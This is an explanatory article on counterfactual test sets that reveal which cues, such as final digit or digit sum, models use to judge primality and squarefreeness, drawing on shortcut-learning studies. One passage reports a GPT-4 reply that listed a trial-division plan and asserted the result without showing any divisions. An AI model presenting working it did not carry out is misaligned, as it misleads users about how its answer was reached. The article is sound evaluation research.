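# Counterfactual test sets for finding which cues a model uses on number questions

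## The question, and the arithmetic it needs

The answer to "Is 1,147 prime?" is no, because 1,147 = 31 × 37. Someone who does not know this can reach an answer in at least three ways. The quickest is to look at the final digit. Many primes end in 7, so perhaps 1,147 is prime. A more careful person tries a few small factors, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, finds that none divides 1,147, and also calls it prime. The slowest way is to try every prime up to the square root of 1,147, which is a little under 34. The last of these primes is 31, which divides 1,147.

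A language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, can answer the question too. If it answers "yes", it may have relied on the final digit or on a few small factors. If it answers "no", it may have found the factor 31, its training text may have contained the line "1,147 = 31 × 37", or it may answer "no" to most questions of this kind. We can't tell from a single reply which explanation is right.

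Counterfactual test sets can help show which cues a model uses to answer number questions. A *cue* is an easily detected feature of the number or question that correlates with the right answer but doesn't determine it, such as a final digit of 7. The *true property* is what the question asks about, in this case being prime. A *shortcut rule* bases its answer on one or a few cues, such as "ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so prime". A *counterfactual test set* is a set of inputs chosen so that the cue and the true property give different answers. A model that relies on the cue gets these inputs wrong in a predictable direction.

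### Final digits and digit sums

A whole number above 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it, and composite otherwise. The number 1 is neither. A semiprime is a product of exactly two primes, which may be equal, so 1,147 = 31 × 37 and 961 = 31 × 31 are both semiprimes. A rough composite is a composite with no prime factor below a stated bound. For example, 1,147 is a rough composite for the bound 31, and 1,127 = 7 × 7 × 23 is one for the bound 7 but not for the bound 11.

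A number's final digit can show that it isn't prime because we write numbers in base 10. Any whole number is a multiple of 10 plus its final digit. For example, 1,147 is 1,140 + 7. Both 2 and 5 divide every multiple of 10, so whether either divides the whole number depends only on the final digit. Numbers that end in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 are multiples of 2, and numbers that end in 0 or 5 are multiples of 5. Above 5, all of these are composite, so a prime above 5 can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

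A number's last digit can prove that it is composite, but not that it is prime. Any number above 5 that ends in 4 is composite. A final digit of 7 rules out only 2 and 5 as prime factors, so the number may still be composite, as 27, 57 and 77 are.

Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a rule that labels numbers with those endings prime, and all others composite, never mislabels a prime above 5. Its only errors in that range are composites that it labels prime. A test set of numbers that the rule gets wrong therefore contains only composites, apart from the primes 2 and 5. A model that calls every number composite would get all of those composites right, so the test also needs primes for comparison.

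The digits also reveal whether 3 is a factor. Each power of ten is one more than a string of nines (1,000 = 999 + 1, 100 = 99 + 1, 10 = 9 + 1), so 1,147 splits like this:

1,147 = (999 + 99 + 4 × 9) + (1 + 1 + 4 + 7) = 1,134 + 13

Every term in the first bracket is a multiple of 9, so 3 divides the bracket. So 1,147 leaves the same remainder on division by 3 as the second bracket, which is the sum of the digits, 13. That remainder is 1, which means 3 is not a factor of 1,147. The same argument works for 9.

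Changing one digit of 1,147 gives 1,137, which is divisible by 3 because its dig
sum is 12 (1,137 = 3 × 379). A person who looks only at the final digit calls 1,137 prime, but a person who tries small factors finds the 3. Both wrongly call 1,147 prime. Catching different shortcut rules therefore takes different composites.

Digit tricks also exist for 7, 11, 13 and other primes, so how easy a factor is to detect is a matter of degree. These tricks are longer, and carrying one out is more or less doing the division.

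### Trial division

The slow method is called trial division. Fibonacci described it in his *Liber Abaci* of 1202, and his version already stopped at the square root. It can stop there because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Suppose n = a × b, with a and b both greater than 1. If both were larger than √n, their product would be larger than n. So at least one of them is no larger than √n, and any prime that divides it is no larger than √n either.

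The square root of 1,147 is between 33 and 34, since 33 × 33 = 1,089 and 34 × 34 = 1,156, so no divisor above 33 needs trying. Composite divisors can also be skipped, because if 15 divided 1,147, then 3 would too. That leaves eleven primes. The square root of the prime number 1,117 is also between 33 and 34, so it needs the same eleven divisions. The remainders are as follows.

| Divide by | Remainder of 1,147 | Remainder of 1,117 |
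|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 | 3 | 6 |
| 13 | 3 | 12 |
| 17 | 8 | 12 |
| 19 | 7 | 15 |
| 23 | 20 | 13 |
| 29 | 16 | 15 |
| 31 | 0 | 1 |

The column for 1,117 contains no zero, so 1,117 is prime. The column for 1,147 has a zero in the last row, so 1,147 is divisible by 31 and is not prime. Someone who stopped after 29 would have done ten of the eleven divisions correctly and still wrongly concluded that 1,147 is prime.

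Checking a few small factors is therefore trial division stopped early, and how well this shortcut works depends on the size of the numbers. The rule "no prime factor below 31, so prime" is correct for every number from 2 to 960. It first fails at 961 and next at 1,147.

### Two numbers with the same cues

The numbers 1,147 and 1,117 differ in one digit. They have the same final digit and the same remainder on division by 3. The first three rows of the table agree because the numbers are 30 apart, and 30 = 2 × 3 × 5. Anyone who uses only these features must give both numbers the same answer, and so gets exactly one right.

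The word "counterfactual" normally refers to how things would have gone if something had been different. This makes sense for a photograph, since the cow in it could have stood on a beach instead of a meadow and still been a cow. It doesn't make sense in the same way for 1,147, which is the product of 31 and 37 and could not have been prime. Changing one of its digits produces a different number, not an altered version of the old one.

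The counterfactual changes the question. If the model was asked about 1,147, we can ask it about 1,117 instead and see whether its answer changes, as it should. The two numbers have similar cues but differ in the property the question asks about.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) formalizes this comparison for language tasks. It starts from one input, the pivot, and a measure of distance between inputs. A contrast set is any sample of inputs within a small distance ε of the pivot, each with its correct answer. A model has "contrast consistency" on the set only if it gets every member right.

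To apply this to numbers, one has to choose a measure of distance, and two numbers should count as near when they match on the cues the model might be using. The prime closest in value to 1,147 is 1,151, which is only 4 away. But it ends in a different digit and leaves a different remainder on division by 3, so a model could use either cue to treat the two numbers differently. The prime 1,117 is a much better partner even though it is 30 away, because it matches 1,147 on both cues.

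If the pair is scored as a unit, a model fails when it relies on the final-digit rule, or when it answers "prime" to everything or "composite" to everything. Random guessing still passes one pair in four, though. A model could also get both numbers right for a bad reason, because they differ in their tens digit, their digit sum (13 against 10) and how many 1s they contain. A test therefore needs many pairs, and these accidental differences should vary from pair to pair.

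### Why test with questions alone

Nobody needs a language model to answer the question about 1,147, because a computer can do the eleven divisions almost instantly. The aim is to learn which cues the model uses. A researcher with a copy of the model's weights (the values that training adjusts) can look for those cues in the model's computation. But many models are available only as a service that takes in text and returns text, so outsiders must rely mostly on choosing good questions.

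A correct answer does not show how the model reached it, and even an answer that comes with working may not. In a 2023 case, the newsletter AI Snake Oil examined replies that Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou had collected from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One reply began with a plan to check 19,997 against the primes up to its square root, followed by a correct list of all thirty-three primes from 3 to 139. The reply included no divisions, only the statement that none of these primes divides 19,997 and the correct conclusion that the number is prime.

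AI Snake Oil concluded that the models mostly "pretended" to run the procedure. In its view, writing out a remainder for each prime would have been clear evidence of calculation, while merely asserting the result for each prime in turn would be a grey area. "Pretended" may be too strong, because the reply does not show how the model reached its answer. But it is hard to dispute that a model could have produced exactly the same text after arriving at "prime" without calculating. That version of GPT-4 is long out of date, but a right answer from any version does not by itself show which method produced it.

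### Where the method comes from

The practice of testing models on questions where a cue points to the wrong answer comes from work on language and image models. Those models are several generations old, so the results are dated, but the test design is still used. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models used a shortcut, judging that the second sentence follows whenever all its words occur in the first. In the standard training set, 2,158 examples fitted this rule and 261 went against it. The researchers generated new sentence pairs to test this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half, which includes pairs like "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

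All four models had scored well on the ordinary test. On the new pairs, they were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it gave the wrong one. Scores that low are more informative than scores near 50%, which a model could get by guessing. Scores still varied by sentence type within the word-overlap pairs, where BERT, then a state-of-the-art model, got 39% on one type and 0% on another.

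In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) group such cases under the name "shortcut learning" and give a simple example. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore have sorted the pictures equally well by shape, by the amount of white (moons are smaller), or by position. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout would not show which rule it used. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using position. Geirhos and colleagues also repeat a much older story, which they heard from a colleague, about rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

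Number questions are easier for a tester to work with than sentences or pictures, partly because their answers don't depend on judgement. Anyone can check whether 1,147 is prime by calculation. Geirhos and colleagues admit that which rule counts as the intended one for a picture depends on the observer, and McCoy and colleagues had to merge two of their three answer categories because the line between them was often unclear. A tester can also generate unlimited new number examples and count exactly how often a final digit of 7 goes with being prime, whereas a researcher who works with photographs has to estimate how often cows stand on grass.

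## How well shortcut rules score on ordinary numbers

Of the 9,000 four-digit numbers, 1,061 are prime. The scores below show how well shortcut rules would do on these numbers. They come from these two counts and some arithmetic on remainders, not from testing a model.

Of the 9,000 numbers, 3,600 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. These include all 1,061 primes and 2,539 composites. The final-digit rule labels all 3,600 prime, so it gets only those 2,539 composites wrong and scores 71.8% (6,461 out of 9,000). A program that always answers "composite" scores higher, at 88.2%, because 7,939 of the numbers are composite.

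Adding the digit sum helps, but not enough to catch up. Exactly eight of every 30 consecutive numbers have no factor of 2, 3 or 5, so the combined rule labels 2,400 of the 9,000 four-digit numbers prime. Of those, 1,339 are composite, so the rule scores 85.1%.

Checks for divisibility by 7, 11 and 13 remove roughly a seventh, then an eleventh, then a thirteenth of the remaining numbers. These shares are approximate because 9,000 is not a multiple of 7, 11 or 13. The rule first beats "always composite" when it includes the check for 7.

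A tester can lower the score for always answering "composite" to 50% by using equal numbers of primes and randomly drawn composites. The shortcut rules get every four-digit prime right, so each rule's overall score is the average of 100% and its score on composites. The final-digit rule gets 68% of composites right, so it scores 84% overall.

| Rule | Four-digit numbers labelled prime | Score on all 9,000 | Score with equal numbers of primes and random composites |
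|---|---|---|---|
| Always "composite" | 0 | 88.2% | 50% |
| Prime if it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 3,600 | 71.8% | 84.0% |
| The same, and 3 does not divide it | 2,400 | 85.1% | 91.6% |
| The same, and 7 does not divide it | about 2,060 | about 89% | about 94% |
| The same, and 11 does not divide it | about 1,870 | about 91% | about 95% |
| The same, and 13 does not divide it | about 1,730 | about 93% | about 96% |

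Balancing the test therefore raises the shortcut rules' scores. A model could score 92% on the balanced test using only the final digit and the digit sum, which might make it seem able to recognize primes. Full trial division of four-digit numbers uses the 25 primes up to 97, but using only the first six gives about 96%.

The scores are high because most composites are easy for these rules to identify. More than two thirds of four-digit composites are even or end in 5, and only 17% have no factor of 2, 3 or 5. If a tester drew the composites only from that 17%, the score for the rule that uses the final digit and digit sum would fall from 92% to 50%.

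### Published scores against these baselines

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, cite an earlier program that classified numbers up to 9,999 with 84% accuracy, but always answering "composite" would have scored 87.7% on that range. Random guessing also scores well where primes are rare. *Machine Learnability as a Measure of Order in Aperiodic Sequences* (2025) includes a random-guessing baseline for a range in which 5.27% of the numbers are prime. A guesser that labels a random 5.27% of them prime is right 90% of the time.

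Lee and Kim trained their own network on a million consecutive integers and tested it on the next two million. They report separate scores for primes and non-primes in each run, which is more informative than a single accuracy figure. The network recognized over 99% of the primes and 79% of the non-primes. The rule "no factor of 2, 3 or 5, so prime" would correctly classify all the primes between 1 million and 3 million and, by the same kind of counting as above, 79% of the non-primes.

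Lee and Kim's number encoding makes this rule a plausible explanation. They represented each number as a position in a 150 by 150 by 150 grid, and one of the three coordinates is the remainder when the number is divided by 150. Since 150 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 5, that coordinate alone shows whether 2, 3 or 5 divides the number.

They also varied how heavily training penalized a missed prime. At a weight of 3, the network labelled everything non-prime, and between 7 and 25 its two scores hardly changed. A network that could also detect divisibility by 7 or 11 would probably have rejected more composites at the lower weights than at the higher ones. The stable scores are consistent with a network that sorts numbers into only two groups, those divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and the rest.

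This evidence is still circumstantial, since another rule could produce the same two percentages. A direct test would check whether the network mislabels multiples of 7 as often as it mislabels products of two large primes.

### Larger numbers

A fixed set of divisibility checks becomes less reliable as the numbers grow. Half of all whole numbers are odd, two thirds of those are not multiples of 3, and four fifths of the rest are not multiples of 5. That leaves 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15 of whole numbers, or eight in thirty, as before. In general, the share of whole numbers with no prime factor up to y is the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p up to y.

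This share is exact, as *The variance of integers without small prime factors in short intervals* (2021) explains, because the pattern of remainders repeats. For large y, a theorem that Franz Mertens proved in 1874 gives a simple estimate:

share with no prime factor up to y ≈ e^(−γ) / ln y ≈ 0.56 / ln y

Here ln is the natural logarithm and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For y = 30, the estimate is 16.5% and the product itself is 15.8%.

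Extra checks soon stop helping much because of the logarithm. Squaring y doubles ln y, so checking every prime below 900 instead of just those below 30 only halves the share of numbers that pass.

Primes also become rarer as numbers grow. According to the prime number theorem, about one number in ln N is prime near a large number N, which is 10.9% near 10,000 and 3.6% near 10^12. But the share of numbers with no prime factor below 30 stays at about 15.8%, so a growing proportion of them are composite. The table gives approximate figures for how this affects the rule "no prime factor below 30, so prime".

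| | Near 10,000 | Near 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of numbers labelled prime | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of those that are prime | 69% | 23% |
| Rule's score on all numbers | 95% | 88% |
| Score of always answering "composite" | 89% | 96% |
| Rule's score with equal numbers of primes and random composites | 97% | 94% |

A number near 10,000 that passes the checks is more likely to be prime than composite, but near 10^12 such a number is composite more than three-quarters of the time. Somewhere above 300,000, the rule becomes less accurate on ordinary numbers than always answering "composite".

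But the score on the balanced test hardly changes. The rule still rejects about 84% of composites and accepts every prime above 30, however large the numbers get, so the score never falls much below 92%. Using larger numbers therefore does little to reveal the shortcut if the composites are still drawn at random.

Mertens' estimate works here because 30 is small compared with the numbers being tested. If the checks covered every prime up to the square root of N, only primes would pass, and their share is about 1 / ln N by the prime number theorem. Mertens' formula would give 1.12 / ln N, about 12% too high.

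### Predicting whether a number is squarefree

These calculations show what a shortcut rule could score. In one well-documented experiment, a researcher trained models to decide whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 1,147 = 31 × 37 is squarefree, but 961 = 31 × 31 and 12 = 4 × 3 are not. The models scored well above the baseline, and the researcher then worked out which shortcut explained their scores.

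No known method of telling whether a number is squarefree is much better than factoring it. About 60.79% of whole numbers are squarefree (the exact share is 6/π²), so always answering "squarefree" is right about that often.

In *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) wanted to see whether a model could find anything beyond the obvious shortcut. An ordinary network trained on the numbers themselves slowly learns to check for the factors 4, 9, 25 and so on. Answering "squarefree" whenever these checks find nothing is right about 96.7% of the time, which Lowry-Duda, crediting the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, describes as "nearly 100% accuracy and nearly 0% understanding". The rule scores this well because most numbers that are divisible by a square are divisible by a small one.

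To block that shortcut, he gave the model each number's remainders on division by the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541, instead of its digits. The number 12 becomes 0 for the prime 2, 0 for 3, 2 for 5, 5 for 7, and so on. These remainders don't directly show whether 4 divides a number, because 10 and 12 both leave 0 on division by 2. They do determine every number in the experiment, since the product of the 100 primes is far larger than any of those numbers. But recovering the number takes a calculation based on the Chinese remainder theorem, so checking for squares is hard.

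Lowry-Duda drew two million numbers at random from 2 to 10^13 and used 90% for training and the rest for testing. His models were small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with about ten million parameters. He took the approach and some of the code from Charton's *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor* (2024), which studied a different number problem.

Within 200,000 training examples, the best model reached 70.64% accuracy, almost ten points above the baseline. Further training did not improve it.

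### The explanations that failed

Perhaps the models were partly reconstructing each number from its remainders. Lowry-Duda tested this idea by training similar models on five related tasks:

- With the remainders for the first 10 primes, models had to output the number itself. They failed completely.
- With all 100 remainders, they had to tell whether the number was in the lower half of the range. They did no better than chance.
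- With all 100 remainders, they had to give the remainder on division by 4. They did poorly, which surprised Lowry-Duda because a number divisible by 4 is never squarefree.
- With the remainder for 3 left out, they had to work it out from the other 99. They did no better than chance.
- With remainders for the second hundred primes, from 547 to 1,223, they had to predict whether the number was squarefree. Again they did no better than chance.

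The last result suggested that particular primes mattered. Remainders for the second hundred primes also determine the number, so a model that could reconstruct numbers should have done well with those too. Lowry-Duda next trained a model on the remainders for 2 and 3 alone. It scored 70.1%, so the other 98 remainders had added almost nothing.

### Why parity is enough

Lowry-Duda then proved that even the remainder for 3 is unnecessary. He used generating functions, but a more elementary argument also works. An even squarefree number contains exactly one factor of 2, so it is twice an odd squarefree number. The even squarefree numbers up to X therefore match the odd ones up to X/2, which are about half as numerous as the odd ones up to X. So two thirds of squarefree numbers are odd and one third are even.

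Half of all numbers are odd and half are even, which gives these chances:

- An odd number is squarefree with probability (2/3 × 0.6079) / 0.5, or about 81.05%.
- An even number is squarefree with probability (1/3 × 0.6079) / 0.5, or about 40.52%.

The best guess from parity alone is "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones. This rule is right for 81.05% of odd numbers and 59.48% of even ones, an average of 70.26%.

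Knowing whether 3 divides the number changes these probabilities but never the best guess. The same method gives 91% for odd numbers that are not multiples of 3 and 61% for odd multiples of 3, both above one half. The corresponding figures for even numbers are 46% and 30%, both below it. Adding 5 doesn't change any guess either. Adding 7 does, but only for odd multiples of 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, which are squarefree only 44% of the time and make up just one in 210 numbers. This is consistent with Lowry-Duda's calculation of only 70.34% for the best strategy that uses divisibility by the first 25 primes.

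The trained model scored slightly higher, at 70.64%, but the difference is probably due to chance. The published counts cover 20,000 test numbers, and a score near 70% on a sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

The counts also show that the model was not simply answering by parity. It correctly labeled 78% of the squarefree numbers and 59% of the others, whereas the parity rule would correctly label 67% and 76%. Their total accuracy can still be almost the same because an even number that neither 3 nor 5 divides is squarefree about 47% of the time, so a model loses very little accuracy by labeling many of these numbers squarefree. Lowry-Duda's general explanation, that the models use divisibility by small primes, fits these counts better than parity alone does.

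Lowry-Duda (2026), in *Using ML to guide and inspire rigorous computational number theory*, describes another way to find which inputs matter. He scrambled some of the remainders given to his trained model, and its accuracy hardly changed as long as the remainders for 2, 3 and 5 were intact. This check requires no retraining or access to the model's internals, but the tester must be able to change each remainder separately, which isn't possible when typing a number such as "1,147" into a chatbot.

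In his 2025 paper, Lowry-Duda says that he and other mathematicians at first asked the wrong question when they looked for a way to *compute* whether a number is squarefree from its remainders. The training rewarded the model only for *predicting* the answer. A model can predict better than chance from any cue that correlates with the answer, even if the cue plays no part in computing it. He therefore treats success as a sign that the inputs contain some useful information. Failure is weaker evidence that they don't, because the model may have been too small or may not have found the pattern.

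### A property that gives no easy cue

Lowry-Duda also trained models on a harder question, the value of the Möbius function μ(n). It is 0 if n is not squarefree. Otherwise, it is 1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when n has an odd number. For example, μ(1,147) = 1 because 1,147 has two prime factors, and μ(1,117) = −1 because 1,117 is prime.

The models got 50.98% of these right, compared with 39.2% for always answering 0. But all the gain came from distinguishing squarefree numbers from the rest. Among squarefree numbers, they seemed to choose between 1 and −1 at random. Lowry-Duda ended the paper with a challenge to train a model that distinguishes 1 from −1 more than 51% of the time, using only inputs that are quick to compute.

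Two theoretical papers from April 2026 address why this is hard. In *Arithmetic functions and learning theory*, Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026) place the Möbius function in a large class of functions that are complex by a measure based on their Fourier transforms. They prove that any method guaranteed to learn every function in the class needs a number of examples proportional to the size of the range. But the class includes many functions with no arithmetic structure, and Burstein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't rule out a method that learns the Möbius function and fails on the others.

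In *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, Pozdnyakov (2026) proves that as a network's number of inputs grows, the chance that it learns to predict the function even slightly better than always answering 0 shrinks towards zero. The result covers fully connected networks, which are simpler than transformers, of any depth and width. The network receives either a number's remainders for many primes or its digits in a prime base, such as 2 or 3. Training adjusts the weights in small steps with some random noise, and the number of steps can grow only as fast as some fixed power of the number of inputs.

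The proof relies on a symmetry. The network receives each remainder or digit as a point on a circle, and rotating the circles doesn't change how well the training method works. A method that could learn the Möbius function could therefore learn all its rotated versions. Pozdnyakov shows that no single function correlates noticeably with more than a few of these versions, so a limited number of noisy steps can't pick out the right one. The number theory for remainders goes back to a theorem Harold Davenport published in 1937, but Pozdnyakov had to prove a new theorem for digits in odd prime bases.

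Pozdnyakov points out that this agrees with Lowry-Duda's results. A network can partly learn whether a number is squarefree because this correlates with divisibility by small primes, but the sign of μ has no such correlation.

But the theorem doesn't directly cover Lowry-Duda's experiment. His numbers stopped at 10^13, whereas the theorem uses all numbers up to the product of the primes. He also used transformers, and Pozdnyakov notes that a transformer with standard training falls outside the theorem's assumptions, though he expects it to fail too. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary decimal digits either, since 10 is not prime.

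If he is right, a score of 90% on the sign of μ for large squarefree numbers would be hard to explain by an easy cue. Primality is different, because the final digit and the digit sum are enough to score 92% on a balanced test.

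## Composites that pass the easy checks

To catch a rule that checks only a few small factors, a tester has to use only composites with no small prime factors, such as 1,147, which is 31 × 37.

1. Choose a size range, such as the four-digit numbers.
2. Choose a factor bound y. A rule that checks only primes below y will get every composite in the set wrong. With y = 31, this includes a rule that checks all ten primes from 2 to 29.
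3. List the composites in the range that have no prime factor below y.
4. For each composite, draw a prime with the same number of digits, the same final digit and the same remainder on division by 3.

The tester can do the third step without factoring, by multiplying the primes in pairs (31 × 37, 31 × 41, ..., then 37 × 37, 37 × 41, ...) and keeping the products that fall in the range. For four-digit numbers and a bound of 31, this gives 353 composites, from 1,147 to 97 × 103 = 9,991. They make up 4.4% of all four-digit composites, so a random draw of 100 composites would contain four or five of them.

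### Why pairs of primes are enough

A composite below y³ with no prime factor below y must be a semiprime, meaning it has exactly two prime factors. If it had three or more, each would be at least y, so the number would be at least y³. For y = 31 the cube is 29,791, so every composite below 29,791 with no prime factor below 31 is a semiprime, and 29,791 itself is the first exception.

Kaddoura, Abdul-Nabi and Al-Akhrass (2016), in *New Formulas for Semi-Primes*, prove the same fact from the other direction, showing that a number with at least three prime factors has one no larger than its cube root. A tester who wants longer numbers can use this fact to choose a bound. For example, 101 covers all six-digit numbers, since its cube is 1,030,301. With a lower bound, the tester would also need products of three primes to list every composite.

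The converse doesn't hold, because many semiprimes have a small factor. Kaddoura and colleagues count 299 semiprimes up to 1,000 and 2,625 up to 10,000, so 2,326 have four digits. Of these, 574 are even, such as 1,006 = 2 × 503, and only 353 have both factors at 31 or above. About 85% of four-digit semiprimes drawn at random will therefore have a factor below 31.

Raising the bound catches more thorough rules but leaves fewer numbers to test. For four-digit numbers, a bound of 97 leaves only three composites (9,409, 9,797 and 9,991).

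### Drawing the matched primes

The fourth step is easier to carry out with remainders on division by 30. In *Neural Prime Sieves*, Kakkar (2026) uses these remainders as inputs to a network that sorts primes into families, and points out that every prime above 5 leaves a remainder of 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29. Composites with no factor of 2, 3 or 5 leave the same eight remainders. A number's final digit and its remainder on division by 3 together determine its remainder on division by 30, so the tester can sort both lists into eight groups by that remainder and match each composite with a prime from the same group.

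The 1,061 four-digit primes outnumber the 353 composites by three to one, so there are plenty to draw from. But a composite's nearest prime partner may not be close. For 1,007 = 19 × 53, the next two numbers in the same group are 1,037 = 17 × 61 and 1,067 = 11 × 97, both composite, and the first four-digit prime in the group is 1,097.

The range also has to be large enough. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers language models choose, points out that 13 of the 16 odd composites below 100 that don't end in 5 are multiples of 3.

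### Three classes of composite

Odd composites, composites that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and rough composites are easy to confuse. For four-digit numbers, the table shows what share of each class a rule would wrongly call prime. It lists rough composites for two bounds, 7 and 31. Each class contains the one in the row below it.

| Class of composite | How many | "Odd, so prime" | Final digit | Final digit and digit sum | No prime factor below 31 |
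|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All composites | 7,939 | 43% | 32% | 17% | 4% |
| Odd composites | 3,439 | 100% | 74% | 39% | 10% |
| Ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 2,539 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 14% |
| No prime factor below 7 | 1,339 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| No prime factor below 31 | 353 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the rule "odd, so prime" fails on every odd composite. The final-digit rule correctly classifies the 900 that end in 5. Both rules fail on composites that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but nearly half of those are multiples of 3, which a model can detect from the digit sum.

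The last column matters most for testing whether a model can recognize primes in general. A model that checks only the primes up to 29 would correctly classify 86% of the composites ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9. A tester who excluded only even numbers and multiples of 5 could easily mistake that score for evidence of full trial division.

### Which rule accepts which number

The table below shows the answer each rule would give for five composite numbers, so every "prime" is an error. Each column adds checks to the one before it.

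| Number | Final digit only | Also check 3 | Also check 7, 11 and 13 | Also check 17 | Also check 19, 23 and 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,011 = 3 × 337 | prime | composite | composite | composite | composite |
| 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13 | prime | prime | composite | composite | composite |
| 1,003 = 17 × 59 | prime | prime | prime | composite | composite |
| 1,007 = 19 × 53 | prime | prime | prime | prime | composite |
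| 1,147 = 31 × 37 | prime | prime | prime | prime | prime |

A model that labels 1,011 composite and the other four prime gives the same answers as a person who checks only the final digit and the digit sum. A model that also labels 1,001 composite, but the last three prime, seems to test prime divisors up to 7, 11 or 13. Its answer on 1,001 doesn't show which, because finding any one of those three factors is enough to label the number composite.

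The matched primes are 1,031 for 1,001, 1,033 for 1,003, 1,097 for 1,007 and 1,117 for 1,147. No prime fully matches 1,011, because 1,011 is divisible by 3 and the only prime divisible by 3 is 3 itself. The tester can still pair it with 1,021, which has the same final digit but a different remainder on division by 3. This pair is fine for testing the final-digit rule, which doesn't depend on the remainder.

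Five numbers are far too few for a real test, because random guessing has a 1 in 32 chance of producing any particular pattern of five answers. A model may also well have seen the factors of 1,001 in training, since that number appears in so many puzzles and textbooks. Replacing each row with many numbers of the same kind fixes both problems.

### Errors by smallest prime factor

With enough composites, the tester can plot the false-alarm rate (the share of composites that the model calls prime) against the composites' smallest prime factor (7, 11, 13 and so on). The tester then compares this curve with the hit rate, the share of the matched primes that the model calls prime.

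Suppose a model tries every prime up to 13 and calls the number prime if none divides it. Its false-alarm rate is zero for composites whose smallest factor is 7, 11 or 13, then jumps at 17. The position of the jump shows how far the checks reach. Beyond 13, the checks can't distinguish the composites from the matched primes, so the model should call both prime equally often. If it calls 90% of the primes prime, the false-alarm rate should jump to about 90%. If the rate levels off at 60%, the model has some other way of recognizing some of the composites, such as making further checks only some of the time or having seen their factorizations.

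A curve that rises gradually is harder to interpret because the curve alone doesn't distinguish between two explanations. The model may check every prime but make more mistakes with the larger ones. Or it may do each check perfectly but stop at 7 on one question and at 23 on another, so that averaging over many questions turns the separate steps into a slope.

A flat line can mean several things, depending on its height and the hit rate:

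- If it lies at the hit rate and the hit rate is high, the model's answers do not depend on the factors being plotted. The final-digit rule produces this line, and so does a model that calls everything prime.
- If it lies near zero and the hit rate is high, the model recognizes composites and primes alike, whatever the smallest factor.
- If both are near zero, the model calls almost everything composite.
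- If both are near 50%, the model may be guessing.

So the curve means little without the primes.

The choice of composites can also produce a slope. Composites with a small smallest factor often have other small factors, so the model has more chances to recognize the number as composite. To avoid this, the tester can use only semiprimes, for example by replacing 1,001 (7 × 11 × 13) with 1,043 (7 × 149).

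Even then, the larger factor tends to shrink as the smaller one grows. Among four-digit semiprimes, the partner of 7 can be as large as 1,427, while the partner of 97 is never above 103. A change along the curve could therefore come from the larger factor. Repeating the test with six-digit numbers helps separate the two effects, because a model with a fixed list of checks should show its step at the same prime as it did with four-digit numbers.

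Using longer numbers also provides more semiprimes whose smallest factor is large. Among four-digit semiprimes, 191 have a smallest factor of 7, but only 55 have 31 and only 3 have 97. A false-alarm rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points when measured on 55 numbers, and a rate measured on 3 is close to meaningless. More than a thousand six-digit semiprimes have a smallest factor of 97.

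### How people judge primes

People also stop too early. In *Understanding Primes*, Zazkis and Liljedahl (2004) asked 116 trainee elementary-school teachers whether F = 151 × 157 is prime and had them explain their answers. The trainees had just finished a chapter on number theory and had calculators. The question shows two factors of F, so it needs no calculation, but 42 trainees answered that F is prime.

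Eight of the 42 multiplied the factors to get 23,707 and then checked it only for small divisors. Some tried the familiar primes up to 19 or 29, and one used only the school divisibility rules for numbers up to 10. Zazkis and Liljedahl infer that these participants believed, without saying so, that a composite number must have a small prime factor. They compare these answers with an interview from an earlier study, in which a student said that 391 (17 × 23) was prime after dividing it by a few small primes. She explained that factoring breaks a number into its smallest parts, which led her to expect the parts to be small.

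Another six of the 42 trainees misapplied divisibility rules. One said F, which is 23,707, is prime because it ends in 7 and its digit sum, 19, is prime. One trainee besides these six based their argument on F being odd.

But the most common reason, given by 24 trainees, was that 151 and 157 are both prime, so their product must be prime too. Someone who had seen only the 42 wrong answers, and knew that F has no factor below 151, might have blamed all of them on stopping too early, but only eight trainees gave that reason. A model's wrong answer about a rough composite can be misread in the same way, and it may come with no explanation, or with one that doesn't reflect how the model reached the answer.

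An online game provides data on many more people, though without their reasons. Players of "Is this prime?" have 60 seconds to sort numbers into primes and composites, and the game ends at the first mistake. The Aperiodical's *10 years of the “Is this prime?” game* (2026) analyses about 7.5 million plays, after removing obviously fake entries. Players who saw 57 called it prime 41.5% of the time, and those who saw 51 did so 41.0% of the time. Both are multiples of 3, as their digit sums show. The other numbers that stand out are 87, 91 and 119.

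A number's smallest factor explains these errors poorly. The Aperiodical's *Are you sure 51 isn't prime?* (2016), an earlier analysis of just under 350,000 games, gives the following error rates for some multiples of 3.

| Number | Share of players shown it who called it prime |
|---|---|
| 33 = 3 × 11 | 15.6% |
| 63 = 3 × 3 × 7 | 16.3% |
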